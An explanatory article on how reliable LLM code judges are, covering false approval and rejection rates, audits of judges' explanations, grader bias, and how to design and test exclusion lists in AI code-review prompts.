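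One task calls for a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. The judge approved two programs that returned ten, and the benchmark counted both approvals as mistakes. Another task's test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

An automatic review by language models reported at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Because the reviewers were also LLMs, some of these reports may be unfounded, although the review independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported. For the contest problems, Elasky and colleagues used a version of the dataset with improved tests, so bad labels probably explain fewer of the false approvals there.

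### What tips a judge towards approval

The contest judges' prompt required more evidence to reject a program than to approve it. A judge needed a specific input and a trace showing the wrong output to reject a program, but only one non-trivial example that worked to approve it. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore contrived corner cases and the line "When in doubt, lean toward 'correct'."

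The contest prompt also encouraged rejection by telling the judge to distrust the author's defence and check the code independently. When Elasky and colleagues read a sample of verdicts that had switched from approval to rejection during a debate, they found that Qwen3.5-35B tended to invent failing inputs, often with arithmetic mistakes. They then removed four blocks of instructions, including the demand for proof and the advice to lean towards "correct".

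Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct programs and recognising faulty ones. Without the four blocks in the prompt, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the program, but gpt-oss-20b's fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Answers in an unreadable format also became more common, which may explain part of that fall. The choice of model mattered more than the wording here. With the original prompt, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B raised the score from 0.66 to 0.80.

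Whether a judge leans toward approval or rejection can also depend on what else it reads. The next table adds two judges that assessed answers to visual puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Each cell gives false approvals followed by false rejections, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge and task | Answer alone | With the author's defence | With the defence and a critic |
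|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

On the puzzles, the author's defence nearly eliminated false rejections because it helped the judge recognise a correct rule, but it also made wrong rules more convincing. Claude Opus 4.5's total error fell from 37.0% to 30.3%, even though its false approvals rose by more than two-thirds.

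Adding a critic to the defence lowered false approvals for three of the five judges. It didn't help gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B, whose critics were hardly better than the judges at telling correct programs from faulty ones, and the judges seldom checked the critics' claims. With Qwen3-4B, the full debate mostly replaced false rejections with false approvals.

### The same accuracy with opposite errors

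GPT-5.4 judged 83.8% of Mahmud's circuits correctly, and gpt-oss-20b judged 83.3% of the contest programs correctly when it saw only the program. But they mostly made opposite errors, with false rejections accounting for 33 of GPT-5.4's 37 mistakes (89%) and false approvals for 78% of gpt-oss-20b's.

A judge's accuracy can also stay stable while its lean towards approving or rejecting answers changes. *SLMJury* tested 16 small models as judges of answers to maths, science and general-knowledge questions, with a reference answer in view. The best, Phi-4, agreed with the oracle on 89.55% of 64,824 verdicts. Giving the top judges one of six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, changed their accuracy by at most 0.55%. The personas could still have changed the kinds of errors the judges made. If a strict persona removed 300 false approvals and added 300 false rejections, accuracy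 would stay the same.

A team that wants to correct a judge needs to know the two rates separately. An instruction that discourages complaints could address most of GPT-5.4's mistakes on the circuits. For gpt-oss-20b on the contest programs, it could address at most 22% of the mistakes. The other 78% are approvals of faulty code, which the instruction might make more common.

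## How people check a judge's reasoning, and what they find

To find out why a judge gives wrong verdicts, someone has to read its reasons and compare them with the code, because the two error rates show only how often it is wrong and in which direction. Researchers who did this found that many wrong verdicts, and some correct ones, were based on defects that didn't exist. They also found verdicts counted as mistakes where the judge was right and the oracle was wrong.

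### Why matching verdicts aren't enough

As the use-after-free example showed, a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) sorts models' answers by whether the verdict is right and whether the reasoning is. The models had to accept or reject definitions of technical terms, but the same four combinations apply to code:

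| | Accurate reasoning | Inaccurate reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the oracle | The judge names the real problem, or correctly finds none | The judge blames something that isn't the problem |
| Verdict differs from the oracle | The criticism is true, but the judge's standard is too strict | The judge misreads the material or invents a fault |

A judge that invents faults needs a different remedy from one that applies too strict a standard, but accuracy doesn't show which problem a judge has, because it is calculated only from the verdicts.

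### From a pile of verdicts to a table of causes

A thorough check has seven steps:

1. Draw one sample of verdicts that match the oracle and another of verdicts that don't.
2. Hide which model wrote each reason.
3. Split each reason into claims that can be true or false on their own.
4. Test each claim against the code and the written requirement, by reading, by running the program or by looking up a rule of the language.
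5. Assign each false claim to a category.
6. Have a second reader label the same cases without seeing the first reader's labels, and let a third person settle disagreements.
7. Count the cases in each category.

Suppose the task is to return the average of the positive numbers in a list that contains at least one, and a judge rejects this program:

```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    total = 0
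    for n in nums:
        if n > 0:
            total += n
    return total / len(nums)
```

The judge's reason contains three claims: "`total` is uninitialised, the average divides by the wrong count, and an empty list causes a crash."

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `total` is uninitialised | The second line sets it to 0 | False: code misread |
| The average divides by the wrong count | For `[4, -2]` the program returns 2, but the answer is 4 | True |
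| An empty list causes a crash | It does, but the task rules out empty lists | Requirement invented |

A judge can reach the right verdict and name the real bug, yet make two other complaints that are unfounded. Labeling the whole reason "good" hides the unfounded complaints, and labeling it "bad" hides the correct one. Jin and Chen's list has the same limitation because it assigns each false rejection to one category, which makes the shares add up to 100% but hides any second mistake. *Beyond True or False* (2026) identified twelve kinds of flawed reasoning in a sample of 400 reports about security flaws and found that errors often occur together.

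The terminology study sampled 50 correct acceptances and 50 wrong rejections of sound definitions. Equal samples provide enough of each outcome to study, but combining their counts would misstate how common each mistake is unless the judge produces the two outcomes equally often.

The final count shows which false complaints a judge makes most, and a prompt writer can use it to choose what to forbid.

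### Eight older models and 240 wrong verdicts

Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions. The models ranged from DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to GPT-4 Turbo and are all several generations old, so their error rates are out of date. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and approved 50% of the faulty ones. In Python, it rejected 54% of the correct functions and approved 35% of the faulty ones.

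To find out why the models misjudged code, the researchers randomly picked 15 false approvals and 15 false rejections from each model, 240 cases in all. Three researchers separately read the prompt, function, score and model's reason for the same 30 cases, and wrote labels for what had gone wrong. They then met and merged their labels. A fourth researcher joined for the remaining cases. Two people labelled each case, adding new labels where needed. Two others, who had done none of the original labelling, settled the conflicts.

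| Wrong verdict | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection | The judge described faulty statements that weren't in the function, or said a requirement was missing when the code met it | 33% |
| False rejection | The judge misunderstood statements that were there | 19% |
| False approval | The judge missed wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the description asked for | 37% |
| False approval | The judge didn't know that the task needed particular objects or other code from the project | 32% |
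| False approval | The requirement was ambiguous | 27% |

The two main reasons for false rejections, both misreadings of the code, accounted for about half the cases. Less common reasons included complaints about inefficiency and about code that the judge wasn't shown, such as part of Java's standard library. A few of the rejections were correct, because the tests had passed a faulty function.

Crupi and colleagues point out that the ambiguous requirements aren't really the judge's fault. Missing context explained about a third of the false approvals, but the judges did no better overall when the researchers repeated the analysis on the 138 problems that need no outside code. Giving a judge the rest of the project might therefore fix some verdicts without making the judge reliable.

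These shares also give every model equal weight. Three of the eight models agreed with the tests about as often as they would have by chance, so much of the table describes models that couldn't do the task. The sample also contained only wrong verdicts, so it can't show how often a correct verdict had a bad reason.

### Testing understanding with altered programs

Crupi and colleagues studied correct verdicts differently. They took 332 correct programs that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo had approved, and made two new versions of each. They used a tool to add a bug to one version. They changed the other without affecting its behavior, by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping the two branches of an `if`, reordering two independent statements, renaming a variable or adding a line that did nothing.

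A judge that approved the original because it understood the code should reject the buggy version and approve the one with harmless changes. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but they were much worse at recognising that the harmless changes made no difference.

| Harmless versions rejected | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46% | 54% |

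GPT-4 Turbo detected 97% of buggy Python programs but also rejected 36% of harmless rewrites. The 61-point gap shows that it could often tell the two apart, and Crupi and colleagues reasonably credit it with some understanding of code. The rewriting may not have caused every change of verdict, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The test didn't check for this by asking again about the unchanged programs.

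The method is useful because it requires only a change whose effect on the correct verdict is known, not the judge's own account of its reasoning.

### An audit of 1,309 correct detections

Mahmud read the other half of the evidence: every case in which one of the twelve Verilog judges had correctly rejected a faulty circuit. Reading 1,309 explanations by hand would take a long time, so two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the first pass. They saw the specification, the correct and faulty versions of the circuit and the output of the failed simulation, but not the name of the judge. They used three labels:

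- A grounded explanation names the real defect, at least in part.
- A spurious one names a defect that doesn't exist and misses the real one.
- A vague one says only something like "incorrect logic".

Gemini 3.1 Pro settled the 97 cases on which the two graders disagreed, and a person then checked every explanation labelled spurious. These are the results for six of the judges and for all twelve together:

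| Judge | Faulty circuits rejected (of 114) | Grounded | Spurious | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 113 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 111 | 103 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 103 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 12 | 23 |
| All twelve judges | 1,309 | 1,234 | 50 | 23 |

(Two of Llama's explanations remained in dispute.)

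Overall, 94% of the explanations were grounded. Llama 3.3 70B produced about half of the ungrounded ones, and without it the grounded share rises to 97%. Llama rejected 74% of the faulty circuits but named the real defect in only 41% of them.

Comparing faulty code with a correct version can expose a spurious explanation. In one case, a circuit was supposed to detect a pattern in its last nine inputs, but eight of the nine stored bits never moved. Gemma 4 rejected the circuit, claiming that the output lacked a stage of delay. The correct circuit has the same output line, so the complaint would apply equally to it. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved the faulty circuit and stated that it stored the last nine inputs, which is what the code was meant to do but didn't.

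The 94% figure covers only correct rejections. The same judges also rejected correct circuits 325 times, and there was no real defect to find in those cases, apart from the 12 that concerned the mislabelled module. Across all 1,634 rejections, the judges named a real defect about 76% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the figure is about 58%, compared with 92% in the audit. Both the 76% and the 58% would be lower in a project where fewer than half of the submissions are faulty.

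An explanation labeled grounded can also contain false claims, because the label requires only that it identify the real defect. The reason given for rejecting `mean_positive` would count as grounded, despite its two unfounded complaints. The audit therefore measures how often the judges found the bug, but gives only a minimum for how often they invented one.

### How far to trust the graders

Mahmud's two graders gave the same label 93% of the time. That sounds high, but most explanations were grounded, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

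*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here *κ* was 0.54, which implies a chance agreement of about 84%. The graders achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

Each grader also favoured explanations from its own company's models, even though it couldn't see which model had written them. The bias was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 9 percentage points. The graders may have recognised a familiar style or shared the same misconceptions. Using graders from different companies limits the effect, as does bringing in a third grader to settle disputes, but all three graders were also among the twelve judges under review.

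The human check confirmed 48 of the 50 spurious labels. In the other two cases, the graders themselves reported a mistake that wasn't there. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash's explanation relied on a valid rule of logic, and in the other, Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking had correctly reported a stored value that never changed.

Checking only the explanations labeled spurious can't reveal any that the graders wrongly accepted as grounded. A separate check of 96 explanations labeled grounded, eight from each judge, found no invented mechanisms. But the 95% interval for the rate of invented mechanisms extends to 3.8%, which would be about 47 of all 1,234 grounded explanations, nearly as many as the spurious ones the audit found.

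### When the judge turns out to be right

Reading the reasons can also show that a judge was right. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested judges on answers to factual questions. They changed one fact in the source passages, for instance lowering a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Three models answered questions from the altered passages, and the same three models then checked each answer against the originals.

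An automatic label recorded whether the answer had repeated the planted error. If it hadn't, but a judge still reported an error, the case looked like a false alarm. A human reviewer read 25 such cases:

| What the reviewer found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer contained a different, real error | 22 |
| The label was wrong, and the answer had repeated the planted error | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Genuine false alarm | 0 |

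In one case, the question was about how recent changes by the US Securities and Exchange Commission had affected lease reporting. The answer avoided the planted error but credited the commission with a rule that, according to the sources, came from a different body. The judge had been asked to report any factual error and reported this one, but the label covered only the planted error.

In each case, the reviewer decided separately whether the label was right and whether the judge was right. Someone who checks only whether the judge agrees with the label will blame the judge for disagreeing with wrong labels. The same thing happens with code when tests miss a bug, as Farrag found by reviewing rejected programs that the benchmarks had labelled correct.

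The separate decisions also showed that, of 23 cases in which a judge seemed to have caught the planted error, the judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reason in one and the label was wrong in another. Of nine apparent misses, three were labelling mistakes.

Finding no false alarms in 25 cases doesn't rule them out. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent cases, the upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 12% here. Even that limit favors the judges, because Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to explain the disagreements, not to represent all of them, and only one person reviewed them. That reviewer also judged strictly, counting any claim the sources didn't support as an error. Code judges could do much worse, as Mahmud's rejected circuits show. But a disagreement with the oracle isn't evidence against the judge until someone has read the case.

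### What twenty cases can show

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, studied programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids by solving partial differential equations. They made a faulty version of each of 32 programs, for example by reversing a plus or minus sign. The faulty programs still ran but produced physically wrong results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the programs, first by reading them and then with the option to run experiments.

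The models correctly rejected faulty programs 488 times. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each justification with the correct and faulty code. It recorded whether the justification identified none, some or all of the real defects and, separately, whether it contained any false claim about the code. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason at length, 21% of its justifications contained a false claim and 31% identified no real defect. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one real defect and made false claims in under 5% of its justifications.

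In one program, a reversed sign made the values grow too large for the computer to represent. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the code and detected the invalid values, but incorrectly attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was identical in the correct version.

To check the grader, a human expert labelled 20 of the justifications without seeing the grader's labels. The two sets of labels matched in 18 cases on how many of the defects the justification named, and in 18 on whether it contained a false claim. Agreement on each question was therefore 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. The interval is wide because the sample is small; 90% agreement on 200 cases would have narrowed it to about 85% to 93%.

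The average also doesn't show that the grader and the expert disagreed only where the grader had reported false claims. The grader reported them in six of the 20 justifications, all by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the expert confirmed four. Neither found any in the other 14. If two-thirds of the grader's reports are right in general, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of false claims would be about 14%, not 21%. But with only six cases, the share that are right could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%, which would put the rate anywhere from 6% to 19%.

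Berman and colleagues conclude that the audit supports the grader's reliability, and add that its 21% may be slightly too high. The audit supports the large difference between the two Gemini models, but it is too small to show how often the grader itself invents a mistake. With only one expert, it also can't establish whether the expert or the grader was right in the two disputed cases.

### Did the written reason produce the verdict?

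All of these checks rely on the judge's explanation, but that explanation may not reflect what led to the verdict, especially when the judge gives its verdict first. Even a judge that reasons first may leave out something that influenced its verdict.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether source labels affect LLM judges. The judges compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software. The summaries stayed the same, but their source labels were correct, swapped, replaced by a meaningless badge or absent. Both the rankings and the explanations changed with the labels. The study also measured how much an explanation changed when the ranking didn't, since a judge can reach the same decision and justify it differently.

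They reduced the problem by making the judge write notes with quotations from the source, then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit. This is a stricter form of asking for the reason before the verdict. It ties the scores more closely to the written evidence, but other factors may still influence them.

Despite this objection, the checks are useful because counting false claims directly measures a harm to developers. The claim that `total` is uninitialised is false however the model reached its verdict, and a developer who believes it will waste time or change working code.

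It is less certain that correcting a false claim will change the verdict. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied a similar problem in decisions made by fixed rules. In one example, a family applying for US public housing has too much money and also owns a suitable home, either of which rules them out. A model truthfully explains that their assets are over the limit, but if they reduce their assets and apply again, the home will still disqualify them.

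Arunkumar V collected 20 models' explanations of denied applications. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% mentioned nothing that the applicant could change to reverse the decision. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct barely helped to identify these explanations, but a strong model could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

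The comparison with code judges is loose, because the rules of a housing programme can be listed in full, unlike the influences on a model's verdict. But a judge may likewise have several objections to a program and report only one. If it rejects a correct version of `mean_positive` because `total` is supposedly uninitialised, and is then told that the second line sets `total` to 0, it may reject the program over empty lists instead. To find out whether the correction worked, someone has to rerun the judge and compare the verdicts as well as the complaints.

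## How a pitfall list is built

A pitfall list is a section of a judge's prompt that lists mistaken complaints the judge must not make. An example entry is "Do not report Java fields as uninitialised."

Prompt writers often add exclusions one at a time, whenever a false complaint annoys someone. Stephen Hemminger wrote a review prompt for DPDK, an open-source toolkit in C for handling network traffic quickly. When a colleague suggested using fewer "do not" instructions, Hemminger (2026), in *[PATCH v13 1/6] doc*, replied that many of them suppress false positives and were "Mostly AI edits after telling it to shut up about something." This is a quick way to silence a complaint, but the writer doesn't learn how common the complaint was, whether the new line works or which real bugs it hides.

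### From a count to a tested entry

A more careful method starts from a table of counted false complaints, like those that Jin and Chen and Mahmud made by reading judges' reasons. It has six steps:

1. Choose which categories to exclude, starting with the frequent ones.
2. Write one exclusion for each.
3. State where it applies and what its exceptions are.
4. Run the judge with and without the entry, on programs that played no part in writing it.
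5. Keep the entry only if the changes in both error rates justify it.
6. Record the version of the list, the judge's model and the results.

For tools that search for unused code, Microsoft (2026) similarly recommends collecting examples before defining the exclusions. It warns that an AI agent left to itself will probably skip the exclusions.

A less common category can be a better place to start than the most common one. "Logic error" was the most common category in Jin and Chen's count, but telling the judge not to report logic errors would rule out most of its work. "Added requirement" was far less common but is easier to exclude, because the judge can check whether the task states the requirement. An entry that stopped every complaint about added requirements would remove at most 14.1% of the false rejections, and fewer if the judge then found another reason to reject the same programs.

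The table should also include correct complaints. If a judge reported uninitialised variables 40 times and 30 of those reports were correct, banning the complaint would hide 30 real bugs to prevent 10 false alarms.

Step 3 matters because a rule without its exceptions can be false. Based on Mahmud's count, a list might include an entry about bit widths in Verilog, first drafted as "A shift never loses bits if the left side of the assignment is wide enough." That is true for the multiplier that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly rejected, but not when code joins several values inside braces, because each value then keeps its own width. If `mul_a` has 4 bits, the expression `{4'b0000, mul_a << i}` has 8 bits, but the shift inside it still has only 4 and can lose some. A judge that followed the rule without this exception would approve code with that bug.

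In step 4, rerunning only the programs that the judge wrongly rejected makes almost any entry look good, because some of those rejections turn into approvals on a second run anyway. At the rate Farrag found for repeated requests, a useless entry would seem to remove about 17% of the wrongful rejections. The old prompt therefore has to run again alongside the new one. Chris Mason, who writes review prompts for the Linux kernel, kept the old prompts available alongside a large revision so that users could compare the two on time, cost and effectiveness (Mason (2026), in *[RFC] AI review prompt updates*).

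A few hand-picked cases can catch a badly worded entry before the full test. Vaughan (2026), in *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md*, relays OpenAI's advice to test each review rule on a change that breaks it, a similar change that is safe, and an unrelated change. Those rules describe what a reviewer should report. For an entry that describes what not to report, the equivalent cases are a program that used to trigger the false complaint, a similar program with a real bug, and an unrelated program whose verdict should stay the same.

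Step 5 needs a decision rule. Suppose an entry lowers the false-rejection rate by Δ*r* and raises the false-approval rate by Δ*a*, and a share *p* of programs is faulty. The entry is worth keeping if:

Δ*r* (1 − *p*) × cost of a false rejection > Δ*a* *p* × cost of a false approval

An entry might lower the false rejection rate by 3 percentage points and raise the false approval rate by 2. If 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, the entry prevents 27 false rejections and adds 2 false approvals, so it is worth including unless a false approval does more than 13.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. If 500 are faulty, it prevents 15 false rejections and adds 10 false approvals, and the threshold falls to 1.5 times. A small test can miss the increase in false approvals. Even if the entry adds none in a test of 100 faulty programs, the true increase could be as high as about 3 points.

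One possible target for the list as a whole comes from the makers of Coverity, a static analyser. According to *Everyone insane or what?* (pm215, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, they advised that more than 30% false reports is bad and aimed for less than 20%. If 10% of programs are faulty and the judge misses a tenth of those, the false-rejection rate must be at most 2.5% to reach 20%. Among Mahmud's twelve judges, only the two versions of Claude Haiku 5.5 were below that rate. Another commenter in the same discussion would accept more false reports from a tool that understands code at a higher level than Coverity does.

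### Five forms of exclusion

Three published prompts show the range of wording. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has a command that searches a code change for security flaws, and the command's prompt is public as *security-review.md*. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes its internal reviewer in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The DPDK prompt is a file named AGENTS.md. Its fifteenth version is Hemminger (2026), in *[PATCH v15 1/7] doc*, posted in May.

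| Form | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Banned topic | Don't report missing limits on how often users can send requests (Anthropic) |
| Corrected fact | These functions always succeed on Linux, so code needn't check their results (Hemminger) |
| Demand for evidence | Quote the added or changed line that causes the problem (Hemminger) |
| Confidence threshold | Report a flaw only if you are more than 80% sure that an attacker could use it (Anthropic) |
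| Limit on scope | Ignore problems in code that the change doesn't affect (Cloudflare) |

Banning a topic removes true complaints along with false ones, sometimes intentionally. Anthropic's prompt has 18 "hard exclusions" (two are numbered 16). One excludes denial-of-service flaws "even if they allow service disruption." These flaws, which let an attacker make a service unavailable, can be real. The prompt lists all the exclusions under "false positive filtering", but many cover findings that Anthropic considers unimportant or out of place, so they are weak evidence of how often the judge invents errors.

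Telling a judge not to report a kind of problem is safest when something else checks for it. Anthropic's prompt excludes outdated third-party libraries because teams manage them separately, and Hemminger's excludes the format of commit messages because a script checks it. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, built a similar division of work into the score. An LLM judge rates small programs that a model writes during training. A syntax error sets the judge's part of the reward to −0.5 regardless of the judge's rating, and a mismatch between a program and its formal description halves the score.

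Corrected facts address mistakes about language rules and libraries. Hemminger's entry names nine functions for coordinating threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) that always return zero on Linux when given valid arguments. A reviewer that demands a check of their return value is therefore raising a false alarm. The entry is easy to verify because it covers only one operating system and a fixed list of functions.

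An incorrect entry can do more damage than a missing one. According to Anthropic's prompt, memory errors such as use-after-free are "impossible in rust". The Rust programming language does prevent them in ordinary code, but code in blocks marked `unsafe` can still use memory after releasing it, and a judge that follows the entry will ignore those errors. The entry about React, a popular library for building web pages, is better. It describes React as generally safe from attacks that insert hostile code into a page, then names the features that bypass the protection, such as `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

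A fact can also be true in one project but not in another. Anthropic's prompt treats environment variables (settings a program reads when it starts) as trusted. That is reasonable for a web service whose operator controls the server, but wrong for a program that runs with more privileges than the user who starts it. In *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, Anthropic advises teams to consider adjusting the filtering rules to their own code.

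Hemminger added a general rule requiring evidence in August because the DPDK reviews referred to functions that didn't exist. Hemminger (2026), in *[PATCH] AGENTS*, requires every finding to rest on code that the reviewer has read, either in the patch or in a file it has opened. The reviewer must quote the line that causes the problem. If it can't, it must delete the finding rather than add a caveat or ask the author to check.

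Checking a judge's quotation against the source code shows whether the judge invented the code, but not whether it drew a wrong conclusion about real code. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash could have quoted the multiplier's shift word for word and still wrongly claimed that the shift loses bits.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires judges' comments to be specific as well as supported by evidence. The judges look for mistakes in long worked solutions, mostly to competition math problems. A judge must quote the solution and name the faulty step. It must also check whether its comment could apply unchanged to a different problem and, if so, rewrite it. Finally, it rates each comment's specificity from 1 to 5 and drops any below 4.

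Telling the judge to rewrite vague comments should remove ones like "incorrect logic", but a false complaint can be very specific. The claim about the shift included the signal's name, its width and the number of bits that would remain. The instruction might even lead the judge to turn a vague suspicion into a detailed false claim.

Confidence thresholds work only if the judge assigns lower confidence to verdicts that are likely to be wrong. Gemma 4 assigned full confidence to nearly all its verdicts on Mahmud's circuits, so an 80% threshold could have removed at most four of its 48 wrong verdicts.

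Anthropic's prompt also sets its threshold inconsistently. The opening instructions require more than 80% confidence, but a later scale rules out only findings below 0.7. On another scale, from 1 to 10, a 7 means "high confidence, likely true vulnerability", yet the final step discards everything below 8. The scores come from a separate step, though, which may make them more useful than a judge's opinion of its own finding. One sub-task looks for flaws, then a new sub-task for each flaw receives the exclusions and estimates how likely the flaw is to be real. The judge therefore has the list during both the search and the filtering.

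All three prompts limit the review to the change itself. Anthropic's and Cloudflare's tell the reviewer not to mention older problems. Hemminger's August version lets the reviewer report an older bug as information, labelled as pre-existing, but not as an error or a warning. The author of the change then doesn't have to fix someone else's bug, and the maintainers still learn about it.

### Three drafts of an entry on uninitialised variables

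Hemminger's prompt instead includes this complaint, worded as "Uninitialized variable use in a reachable code path", among the bugs that the DPDK reviewer should always report. The closest published exclusion is the line in Bayer and colleagues' prompt that accepts reads of uninitialised memory. That line suits a benchmark where those reads are intentional, but not ordinary code review. The three drafts here are invented examples, and nobody has measured their effect.

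The first is a blanket ban:

> Do not report uninitialised variables.

The second corrects the judge's knowledge of the language and states its limits:

> Java gives every field a default value of 0, false or null. C sets variables to zero if they are declared `static` or outside any function. Do not report these as uninitialised. Do report default values that cause a wrong result or a crash, and local variables in C that the code reads before assigning.

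The third asks for the path:

> Report a variable as uninitialised only if you can quote its declaration and the line that reads it, and can list the branches and calls on a path between the two that never assigns it. If the answer depends on a function you cannot see, write "cannot tell" and name the function.

The next table applies the drafts to the four pieces of code used to introduce this complaint: the C function that adds prices to `sum`, the Java class with the field `count`, the C code that fills `a` and `b` with `sscanf`, and the three lines that call `read_level`. It assumes that the judge follows each draft exactly.

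| Code | Right answer | Blanket ban | Language rule | Named path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sum` in C | Report the bug | Bug missed | Bug reported | Bug reported |
| `count` in Java | No complaint | No complaint | No complaint | False complaint possible |
| `a` and `b` with `sscanf` | No complaint | No complaint | False complaint possible | No complaint |
| `level`, set by unseen code | Cannot tell | Nothing reported | Guess possible | "Cannot tell", names `read_level` |

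The blanket ban prevents both false complaints, but it also makes the judge miss the real bug. The ban would appear to work perfectly on a benchmark that contained only correct programs.

The language rule fixes the Java complaint but not the `sscanf` one, because `a` and `b` are local variables in C, which the judge must still report under the rule. The rule makes an exception for wrong results and crashes because a default value can be a mistake. A field meant to hold the smallest number seen so far shouldn't start at 0 if all the numbers are positive, and adding an item to a list that is still null will crash the program. Without the exception, a judge might dismiss both bugs as complaints about initialisation.

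If the judge must name the path to the uninitialized read, it can still report `sum`, since the path is short: the declaration gives no value, the loop starts if *n* is at least 1, and its first pass reads `sum`. For `a` and `b`, it would have to find a case in which `sscanf` returns 2 without storing both numbers, and none exists. But a judge that doesn't account for Java's default values can quote the declaration of `count` and the line `count++`, find no assignment between them, and wrongly report a bug. The language rule and the named path prevent different mistakes, so a list for a project in both languages needs both.

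The right answer for `level` changes once the judge can open other files. It should then find that `read_level` returns early when the sensor is off, and report that path. The Linux kernel documentation quotes a patch description, as an example that needs improvement, which covers a similar case. The function `cpu_timer_sample_group` can return an error without writing to the variable it was given, and the patch makes the calling code check for that error before using the variable. A judge following the third draft would have to name that path.

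Hemminger's two versions treat `level` differently from each other and from the draft. In May, a reviewer that saw only the three lines could report `level`, with a note about its confidence, if it thought a bug was at least 50% likely. Since August, it has had to read the function or leave the matter out, so the possible bug goes unreported when the reviewer sees only the patch. A "cannot tell" line would mention it, but in a change that calls dozens of unseen functions, a reader would soon stop reading such lines.

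A false complaint about initialisation can also lead to a worse program. The usual response is to add `= 0` to the declaration, but Hemminger's prompt advises against meaningless starting values because they suppress the compiler's warning about uninitialised variables. If someone later deletes the line that assigns the real value, the compiler won't report the mistake.

### Which mistake the prompt favours

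Two of these prompts give opposite instructions for uncertain bugs. Anthropic's reads, "Better to miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives." Hemminger's May version tells the reviewer to report a possible bug that may turn out to be safe rather than miss a real one, and to restore any bug it has talked itself out of reporting. For style and formatting issues, it requires more than 80% confidence instead of 50%. Cloudflare's reviewer can report a warning and still approve the change, and blocks it only for a critical problem or a risk to live systems.

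Preferences of this kind are hard to combine with exclusions. Hemminger's August version keeps the 50% threshold for correctness bugs, and under it a possible use-after-free is worth mentioning even if the reviewer isn't certain. But in a final check, the reviewer must delete any finding that contains words such as "potentially" or "could be". A reviewer that is 60% sure of a bug therefore has to drop it or write as if it were certain. Writing as if it were certain would keep the possible false alarm and remove the reader's only sign that it might be wrong.

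### How lists grow and go out of date

The DPDK prompt had 823 lines in Hemminger's third version, *[PATCH v3] doc*, and 1,826 in the fifteenth. Much of that is sample code and style rules, but the "do not flag" entries also grew, and the August change added 160 lines and removed 39. At Cloudflare, a separate AI reviewer checks the instruction files that teams write for AI tools and marks down any file over 200 lines. *Yelled at by LLMs* (2026), a talk on the DPDK reviews, also recommends keeping the file as short as possible, since it takes up much of the text a model can read at once. Roman Gushchin, who helped build the kernel review system Sashiko, suggested in a mailing-list thread with Mason (2026) that a short list of concepts that are hard to see in the code can help with both missed bugs and false alarms. He also suggested that long documentation might backfire.

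One way to keep a list short is to write each entry for a type of mistake instead of a single case. In December 2025 a kernel developer explained why an AI report about a network patch was wrong. Mason (2025) reproduced the error and recognised it as a common type, in which the judge warns that a pointer may be null although another check rules that out. Mason rewrote the general instructions about such pointers and planned to test them on more patches. He would add facts about the network code only as a last resort, to avoid "whack-a-mole". Even with the new instructions, the judge didn't handle the original patch consistently.

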